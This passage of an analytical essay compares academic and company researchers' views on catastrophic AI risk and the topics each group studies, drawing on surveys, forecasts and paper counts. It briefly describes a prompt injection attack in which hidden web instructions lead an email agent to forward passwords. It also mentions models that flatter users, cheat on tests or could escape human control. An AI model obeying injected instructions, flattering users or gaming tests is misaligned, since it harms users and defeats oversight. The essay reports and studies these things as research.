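| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
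| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Academics and company staff gave similar answers, though company staff were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated. Safety researchers' answers differed from both. Judging by the fractions in the averages, the table covers only about 14 company staff and seven safety researchers, so one or two unusual people could change a figure noticeably. Field also recruited most participants from authors at a large machine-learning conference, and his "industry" category includes any company, so staff at OpenAI or Anthropic are grouped with, for example, engineers at banks, who might answer quite differently.

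Most of the safety researchers came through a Cambridge fellowship that teaches people about AI risk and also funded the survey, so they were likely already worried about AI risk when they took the survey.

Field also asked whether participants knew four concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because they help it achieve whatever goal it has. Only 21% knew this concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Among academics, 70% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Safety researchers, however, knew less than the others about some standard topics in machine learning.

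People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

Field's evidence that ignorance leads people to dismiss these risks is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who find the danger implausible may also not bother to read about it. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, and a news article that didn't mention extinction.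 None changed people's views by a clearly measurable amount. People can't learn much from a few minutes' reading, but if ignorance were the main cause, Russell's text should probably have had some visible effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and checks them against events, found a similar pattern across sectors in a larger panel that it questions regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals did not differ systematically. This is the best evidence against a simple split between universities and companies. It does not rule out a split between a handful of frontier companies and everyone else,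 because those companies' staff would make up only part of the industry group.

The largest surveys of AI researchers combine academic and corporate respondents, but they show how common serious concern is among people who publish at leading conferences. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, the same as in 2016. Another survey from that period found 2%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was asked, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

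AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 with 1,580 researchers, according to its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18%, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. The comparable median in 2023 was 5%. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, and the results came out in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

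Individual answers varied enormously around these medians. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more. These surveys therefore aren't evidence of a consensus in either direction. But Hanania goes a little too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything, because even 1% would be a very high chance of killing everyone by the standards of any other industry.

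In the newest and smallest survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 published AI researchers online in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% thought AI could already improve itself recursively with little human involvement, and another 21% expected this within two years. About 30% found it very plausible that such a system would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. The sample is too small to give precise percentages, but the results suggest that the topic is no longer taboo among people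 who publish papers.

Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study's definition included losses of more than $100 billion, which a severe cyberattack might cause without threatening humanity's survival.

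### From dismissal to warnings

For a long time, scepticism about extreme risks was the respectable position in AI research. Researchers had promised human-level machines since the 1950s and had disappointed their funders more than once. In 2009 a panel convened by the AAAI, the field's main American society, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

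A year later Oren Etzioni asked the society's fellows when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, about two-thirds said it was more than 25 years away and a quarter said never. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts didn't consider superintelligence a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that he had asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and that a threat 30 years away could still deserve attention.

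Only a small minority of people in either universities or companies took the danger seriously. Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu when he made his remark, and François Chollet, who wrote a well-known essay against the intelligence explosion in 2017, worked at Google. Some of the best-known warnings came from universities, including those by Russell and by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was also worried early on.

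Geoffrey Hinton, who had divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for a decade, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One of his reasons was that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them almost instantly, which brains can't do. In late 2024 he put the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10% to 20%.

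Yoshua Bengio had spent his career at universities in Montreal and, by his own account, had paid little attention to catastrophic risk because human-level AI seemed so distant. After ChatGPT appeared, he revised his estimate for superhuman AI to between five and twenty years and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a summary of a November 2026 WIRED article, reports that he still wants development to slow down so that society can prepare safeguards.

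Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at close to zero. LeCun worked mostly for Meta when the other two issued their warnings. Someone who knew only the three men's employers would have guessed wrongly which of them was the sceptic.

### Do companies exaggerate the danger?

Some sceptics interviewed by Field and colleagues pointed out that frontier companies answer to investors rather than peer reviewers, and gain from making their technology sound more powerful than it is. A claim that AI might destroy the world implies that it can do almost anything else. If this incentive explained the concern inside companies, staff should sound less worried in private than in public, and even less worried after they leave.

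People at AI companies mostly seem to understate their fears about extreme risks in public. The company researchers in the interviews were anonymous, so they had no publicity to gain, and they still treated recursive self-improvement as a serious possibility. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity within this decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

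Other insiders supported him. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

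The non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

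The people Palisade interviewed are poor evidence of what a typical employee thinks. Smartmania reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that they came disproportionately from safety teams, and that Palisade had released only 12 of its 22 interviews. Former employees may still own company shares. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Still, marketing doesn't easily explain why a company's own safety staff keep telling the public that its products might kill people.

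Exaggeration is a better explanation for company leaders' predicted dates than for researchers' warnings of extinction. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the leaders' predictions of human-level AI by 2026 to 2029 with the longer timelines of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Chief executives raise money on the promise that the technology will arrive soon, whereas a researcher who says it may cause extinction gives investors at least one reason to hesitate. But "human-level AI" has no fixed meaning, so the leaders may predict earlier dates partly because they have an easier target in mind.

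### Who joins and who leaves

Companies might also have many worried people because such people choose to work there. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years has a strong reason to join the company most likely to build it, either to take part or to make it safer, while someone who thinks the idea is silly may prefer a university. Several company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for frontier companies.

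Self-selection alone can produce very large differences in how groups estimate extreme risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who attended an event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with an average of 16.2% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The attendees hadn't seen any secret models, but they were interested enough in AI risk to spend an evening hearing about it.

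Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities for extreme outcomes. Thinking about the risk may have made them worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. Neither the survey nor the high figures among the safety researchers in Field's study show which explanation is right.

Some of the most worried employees leave AI companies. Coxon resigned over safety, and Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Nanda told Palisade he would quit if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. If companies attract believers but also lose the most frightened ones, the remaining staff could become more or less worried over time.

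A proper test of selection would survey the same researchers before they moved to a company and again a few years later, and compare them with similar researchers who stayed at universities. Akcigit and colleagues followed tens of thousands of careers in this way, but employment records contain no information about researchers' beliefs. Until someone conducts such a survey, selection will remain the most plausible explanation for the views of safety teams, and a plausible but untested one for the views of other company employees.

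### What speculation costs an academic

The interviews suggest that academics risk their reputations by talking about intelligence explosions. If so, we would expect them to express more concern in anonymous surveys than under their own names, and senior academics to speak more freely than junior ones.

The survey results fit this fairly well. In Field's sample, which was two-thirds academic, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the community probably doesn't regard the subject as fit only for cranks. Doctoral students may hear a few confident colleagues mock it and wrongly assume that everyone else agrees. It also fits that Hinton and Bengio spoke out when they were already among the most celebrated people in the field and no hiring committee could hurt them. But they are only two people, and many equally secure professors remain unconvinced.

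Nobody has measured the penalty. Researchers could do so by sending referees two versions of a grant proposal, only one of which mentions recursive self-improvement, and comparing the scores. For now, the evidence consists of what a few people told an interviewer, and one of the starkest remarks came from outside academia. Any penalty is probably shrinking, since the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's most prestigious meetings, accepted a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026.

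Academics also have a better reason for caution than fear of embarrassment. Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while specific technical dangers demand rigorous assessment. According to Mediafax, she is particularly worried about AI in nuclear operations. Her objection is reasonable up to a point, since nobody can measure the frequency of human extinction, and a probability of 10% in these surveys is a considered guess. But the lack of a measurement doesn't make the probability low, and a standard of evidence that only past disasters can meet can't be used to assess the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

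### What insiders have seen, and how the forecasts have fared

Company researchers explain the difference by saying that they know more. A former frontier company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies had experienced how fast the models improved, and remembered the arguments for an imminent slowdown that "just turned out to be false". Company researchers also use models months before outsiders do. If this extra knowledge explains their views, they should have predicted recent progress better than outsiders, and outsiders should become more worried when they see the same models.

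Bengio is a good example of the latter, since he changed his mind after using a publicly available product. The rise in the median estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 10% between 2023 and late 2024 also fits. But LeCun and Khlaaf both had experience inside leading companies and weren't persuaded. Access to a new model shows what it can do today, but it gives much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable successor would escape human control.

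Forecasts can test at least the claims about speed, and the sceptics have done badly on some of them. In late 2025 the expert panel predicted the best model's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% a few weeks after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

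That result is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five. Four earlier models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems, and GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. But the institute had already found that experts underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation.

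It happened again in 2026. METR measures AI progress by the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. In a survey that began on April 20, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

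The experts adjusted their views only a little. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely importance by 2040, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture, the same people's average rating rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. Their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition was demanding, since the AI would have to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. Someone could find the benchmark results startling and still expect AGI to take decades.

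These mistakes don't show that company researchers forecast better than academics. The panel includes people from industry, and the sectors made similar predictions, so they presumably made similar mistakes. It would help to compare forecasts that frontier company staff and outsiders made on the same day about the same questions. Without that comparison, insiders can point out that the errors on benchmarks have been in the direction that favours their view, but they can't point to a forecasting record of their own.

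The best-known forecast of an early explosion has also proved too fast so far. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a fictional company whose AI increasingly takes over its research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. When the group checked the scenario against 2025, it found that measured progress had been slower than predicted. The group had treated 2027 as the most likely single year, not as its median estimate, so a somewhat later date would still be consistent with its general view. The slower progress does count against reading the scenario as a timetable.

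Anthropic provided more direct evidence in September 2026, when it reported finding no sustained doubling of its research pace. A company that wanted to exaggerate would have had little reason to publish this. The finding also shows how AI can speed up part of a job much more than the whole. If writing code takes up half the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project becomes only 1.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)), because people still have to choose experiments, wait for chips and interpret results. Many of the researchers interviewed in 2025 had predicted this kind of bottleneck, and 15 of them distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out.

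The absence of a doubling counts against the view that the explosion had already begun, but it is little help in predicting the next few years. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company's research is only 50% faster in early 2026 and doesn't triple in speed until January 2027. A real company on that path might also have reported no sustained doubling in September. The most optimistic company leaders promised human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, so they could still be right.

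Better forecasts of AI progress might not bring the two sides much closer on extinction. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about it. A group of worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group, mostly people with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. The institute asked them to find questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved much during the project. They estimated that learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the roughly 20-point gap between them by about one percentage point.

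## Which risks each community studies

Most research on the risks of AI addresses problems other than extinction, such as whether models follow instructions, whether a hiring tool favours men, and how to stop attackers from taking over an AI assistant. Researchers' choice of topics matters because nobody gathers evidence about a risk that both universities and companies ignore.

Many of these researchers belong to one of two traditions. People in "AI safety" mostly study how to keep very capable systems under human control, and worry about deception and catastrophe. People in "AI ethics" mostly study harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination, and ask who should be held responsible for them. Companies often call ethics work "responsible AI". It is only partly true that companies do the safety research and universities do the ethics.

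### Alignment in companies, bias in universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The papers were published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The study classifies 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

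Because many papers have authors from several institutions, the study also divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, a method called fractional authorship. Suppose four people write a paper, two at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the sample. OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations, Stanford gets a quarter of each, and the remaining quarter is not counted. By this method, the universities have 438 safety and reliability papers and the companies have 255.

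Safety research makes up about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. Other researchers also cite the companies' work far more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, so a student who starts with the most-cited papers will mostly read about topics that companies chose.

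The companies concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which includes measuring what a model can do and looking for its flaws. Both topics are mainly pre-deployment research, the study of a model before release. Post-deployment research, on what happens once people use a model, has stayed a low priority for the companies throughout the period. Academics now do most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues write that only academics still pay attention to these subjects, which is probably too strong.

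The medical chatbot's problem with spelling shows how this division limits research. Strauss and colleagues count unjustified differences linked to education or language as bias, so a study of the chatbot would belong to a topic that mostly academics study. The doctoral student can find the fault by asking the same questions with and without spelling mistakes, but only the company knows how many of its users make such mistakes and what advice they received.

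The contrast between pre-deployment and post-deployment research depends partly on how Strauss and colleagues defined their categories. They labelled alignment as pre-deployment from the start and allowed each paper only one category. Some well-cited papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, therefore counted as pre-deployment alignment research, even though flattery mostly matters once a product has users. Strauss and colleagues also used two language models to examine the testing papers more closely, and estimated that 15% to 35% dealt substantially with use after release. The proportion was similar for companies and universities.

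### High-stakes uses that both sides neglect

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to high-stakes uses and harms. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. The table gives their counts, adjusted for authorship, and the equivalent rates per 1,000 generative AI papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
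|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| False answers and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, addiction, sycophancy and cheating on tests | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Universities publish more on medicine and misinformation, while companies devote about twice as large a share of their papers to false answers and coding errors. Neither publishes much on the other subjects. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm among teenagers who were romantically attached to them. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation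 and filtering, which block harmful requests and answers in many products.

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety research, and many of the matching papers aren't about safety. For example, Strauss and colleagues classified only 26% of the medical papers as safety and reliability research, so research on the dangers of medical AI at these institutions was even scarcer than the table suggests.

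However, the search terms were narrow. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it may have missed papers about patients that contained none of them. Six elite universities are also a poor sample of academic work on practical uses. The thousands of papers in the audit of outdated models show that academics do study these uses, but testing whether a chatbot can diagnose an illness doesn't show what happens to people who rely on it.

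Strauss and colleagues sorted the safety papers with a keyword search and then a language model, which read only titles and abstracts. They name three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different parts of the paper, and do not report having people check the labels. Some labels must be wrong, and although these errors matter little for the large categories, they could noticeably change the small ones. They also left out system cards and did not collect papers from Meta's own website.

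The data end in March 2025, so the proportions could be quite different today. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. As of March, there was hardly any research on the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending emails, and companies now sell many more of them.

### Responsible AI in the wider industry

Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not typical of companies that work on AI. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,771 firms that held at least one American AI patent. Of these, 519 had published peer-reviewed AI research between 2010 and 2022, and only 34.5% of those had published anything on responsible AI.

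They also compared the 100 firms that published the most AI research with 100 leading universities. Responsible AI made up a smaller share of the firms' work, although IBM, Google and Microsoft matched elite universities. Those few companies have been influential. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from three leading responsible AI conferences had at least one company author, and six had only company authors.

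Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with a company author stayed at roughly 20% to 23% at the three responsible AI conferences, while it rose from 29% to 37% at the ten main AI conferences. The responsible AI conferences are also much smaller, with 851 papers over those years compared with about 63,500 at the main ones. Because of this difference in size, it means little that Ahmed and colleagues found more than 250 firms at each main conference but only 33, 28 and six at the responsible AI ones.

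When companies did study responsible AI, they favoured technical subjects such as explaining a model's decisions, measuring fairness and improving accuracy. Academics wrote more about human rights, moral questions and the environment, and both groups wrote about privacy. This comparison is based on 10,408 purely academic papers but only 391 written entirely by company staff.

Ahmed and colleagues found companies working on bias and fairness, while Strauss and colleagues found that companies had largely left these subjects to academics. Both could be right, since the data that Ahmed and colleagues used stop in 2022 and include firms such as IBM, which Strauss and colleagues left out. The two studies also define the field differently. Ahmed and colleagues trained their classifier on papers from the responsible AI conferences, where alignment is a minor subject, so it probably missed much of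 what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Companies devote less of their research than universities do to responsible AI by this definition, but more to safety by the broader definition, which includes alignment. A claim that companies neglect safety research is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether alignment counts.

Ahmed and colleagues looked at which papers American patents cite to find out how much of this research reaches products. The patents cited 88 company papers and 396 academic papers on responsible AI, compared with 7,532 company papers and 15,236 academic papers on conventional AI. A separate set of AI patents cited only three company papers and 17 academic papers on responsible AI.

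Patents may cite few responsible AI papers partly because there are few to cite. For academic work, 396 is 2.6% of 15,236. On their charts of published research, Ahmed and colleagues draw a reference line at one responsible AI paper for every 40 conventional ones, or 2.5%. If the real proportion is close to that, patents cite responsible AI about as often as its volume would predict. The separate set of AI patents ends in 2018, when much of the research was too new to cite.

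Patents are also a poor measure of a company's work on ethics. A company that checks its product for racial bias before launch has no reason to patent the check. IBM gave away a toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness, which would barely affect a count of patents. The interviews with ethics staff, described earlier, are better evidence that responsible AI research has trouble influencing products.

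### How separate are safety and ethics?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted the safety and ethics terms in each paper's title and abstract. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 used terms from both.

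Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself, as the share of links that join two people from the same field. The result was 83.1%. For example, if there were 591 links, with 277 joining two safety researchers, 214 joining two ethics researchers and 100 joining one of each, then 491 of them, or 83.1%, would stay within a field. The same proportions reproduce the paper's separate figures for each field. Of the links that include a safety researcher, 73.5% (277 of 377) join two of them, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2% (214 of 314). If people chose their co-authors at random from two groups of similar size, homophily would be about 50%.

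Some of the difference between 83% and 50% comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to a field based on their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so people who write together automatically tend to fall into the same field. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. That can't be quite right, because if a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write a paper together, at least one of them is no longer exclusive. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned some authors with mixed records to one side, but they don't explain how. Authors with mixed records made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network, all of whom had at least two papers.

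Roytburg and Miller also argue that the two fields depend on a few well-connected people. They found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence is normal for a network of this shape.

Their evidence on distance is also mixed. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But it linked only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. The two fields are probably separate to some degree, but Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" seems too strong for a network in which half the regular authors have worked on both.

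### Does this match the divide between companies and universities?

Roytburg and Miller didn't compare authors by employer, so their network doesn't directly show which risks academic and corporate researchers study. Together with the other counts, it suggests that ethics research is mostly academic but that safety research isn't mostly corporate. Nearly 45% of the conference papers in the network were purely about safety, and most papers at large AI conferences have no company author. Stuart Russell leads a research centre at Berkeley devoted to keeping AI compatible with human interests, and many doctoral students work on alignment without ever joining a company.

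Some of the founding work also came from the community less associated with the topic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned philosophers' worries about advanced AI into a list of technical problems, had authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Timnit Gebru co-wrote two of the best-known papers in AI ethics, one on facial recognition while she worked at Microsoft and one on large language models while she worked at Google.

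Companies also differ widely in what they study. IBM and Microsoft have published a lot on fairness, and Anthropic on alignment. An alignment researcher moving from Berkeley to Anthropic would probably change subjects less than someone moving there from IBM. The divide between safety and ethics therefore describes the difference between frontier AI companies and ethics departments fairly well, but not the difference between companies and universities in general.

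### The same danger, different safeguards

Even when the two sides study the same risk, they may work on different solutions. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an AI agent will obey them. An agent that can read and send your email could be tricked into forwarding your passwords.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 academic papers and 21 agent products, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, for five kinds of safeguard that involve the user.

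| Safeguard | Example | Papers | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | The agent can open files in only one folder | 4 | 16 |
| Approval | The agent asks before it runs a command | 5 | 15 |
| Written rules | The user or developer forbids certain actions in advance | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels | The system marks text from the web as untrusted and restricts what it can trigger | 8 | 0 |
| Intent checks | Another model compares each action with what the user originally asked for | 5 | 0 |

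According to the abstract, academics study trust labels and intent checks the most, but the table shows that they studied written rules more. A fairer summary is that academics did a lot of work on two safeguards that no product used, and fairly little on approval and access limits, which most products relied on.

Claude Code and Cursor let ordinary users write rules in plain language, but none of the 13 papers on written rules studied this. Academics usually assumed that a developer or security expert would write the rules, often in a special programming language, and that a separate program would enforce them. Plain-language rules are easier to write but less reliable, because they depend on the model following them, and a prompt injection attack can stop it from doing so.

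Wang and colleagues think companies chose human approval because they learned from experience that it works better than automatic checks. That may be part of the reason, but approval prompts are also easy to build and make the user responsible for mistakes. They don't work especially well either, because a single programming task can produce dozens of permission requests, and people who see that many tend to stop reading them. An academic system called RTBAS asks only about risky actions. In its developers' experiments, it stopped every targeted attack and made the agent only 2% less useful, but none of the 21 products had adopted this approach.

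The zeros in the table are uncertain because Wang and colleagues relied on public documents up to April 2026, so they would have missed a company that ran intent checks without announcing them. Academics may also reasonably work on safeguards that products will need in five years. But millions of users could have approval fatigue now, and a university team could study it without a frontier model, using some volunteers and an agent that anyone can buy.

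### Orphan risks

Companies also choose which risks they officially watch for, and their choices can change quickly. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard calls a risk an "orphan" when it matters to society but falls outside a company's risk management system.

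Maynard spent two days directing Anthropic's Fable 5 model as it drafted the preprint, then three days rewriting the draft without it. An Anthropic product therefore helped shape an analysis of Anthropic and its competitors, which is a reason to check the interpretation carefully. However, anyone can check the main example against OpenAI's own documents.

In December 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed four kinds of risk to track: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; models acting autonomously; and persuasion, meaning the use of AI to change people's beliefs. Each had a scale from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI limited the framework to severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and dropped persuasion. It said its usage policies and investigations of misuse would deal with persuasion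 instead, but it no longer published thresholds for persuasion or said in advance what it would do if a model crossed one.

In May 2026 much of the same risk returned under the name "harmful manipulation" in a new document that OpenAI published to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI described its work on this risk as exploratory. Maynard sees little evidence that persuasion had suddenly become more dangerous, and argues that regulators had begun to influence the list.

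He suggests that a risk is more likely to stay on a company's own list if it is measurable, severe and easy to audit, and if managing it doesn't put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Persuasion fits several of these criteria poorly. It is hard to estimate how many deaths or how much financial loss a slightly more persuasive chatbot causes, even if it changes the opinions of millions of people.

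Maynard compares companies' documents only with one another, so he doesn't show that universities paid more attention to persuasion. The counts by Strauss and colleagues suggest that they didn't, since about four in every 1,000 papers from both universities and companies were on persuasion and related behaviour. We also can't infer from a company's list how much research its staff do. OpenAI could have studied persuasion throughout 2025, or put it back on the list in 2026 without hiring anyone to work on it.

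### Why the two sides choose different topics

Commercial interest explains some of the companies' choices. Alignment research improves the product by making models more helpful as well as safer. False answers annoy customers, and companies devote a larger share of their papers to this problem than universities do. Publishing a paper on copyright or addiction, by contrast, exposes a company to the legal risk described earlier. Strauss and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's total output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024.

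But commercial interest can't explain why academics published so little on the same subjects, since universities had no chatbots to protect from lawsuits over addiction. It also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic has published research on how its own models flatter users and cheat on tests, which is bad publicity for the company.

Lack of data is a better explanation for the academic gaps. To study how a chatbot affects lonely people over six months, researchers need to follow its users or see their conversations, and the company owns the records. Strauss and colleagues note that outsiders must rely on incidents reported in the press and a few public collections of chats. However, a researcher can test for bias by changing a name or a few spellings in a question, which may be one reason academics have kept working on it. Lack of data explains the gap in copyright research less well, since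 outsiders can test whether a model reproduces a protected text, yet the search found only three academic papers on it.

A lack of data can't explain the gaps in the companies' research, because the companies have their users' conversations. Anthropic built a tool, Clio, to study how people use Claude while protecting their privacy. According to Strauss and colleagues, it covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not the businesses that build products on Claude. Companies could learn a great deal about addiction and persuasion from such conversations. They may already have done so privately, in which case the gap is only in what they publish.

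Intellectual tradition also affects which questions seem important. If people worried about AI tend to join frontier companies, as the previous section suggested, alignment is a natural subject for them to study. Strauss and colleagues criticize this tradition, saying it puts speculative, low-probability disasters ahead of problems that people already have. The two sides disagree about whether the probability is low.

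Roytburg and Miller describe a complaint from each side. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Engineers say that ethics researchers often ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without explaining what to change in a model. Both complaints are sometimes fair, and they give people a reason not to read the other side's papers.

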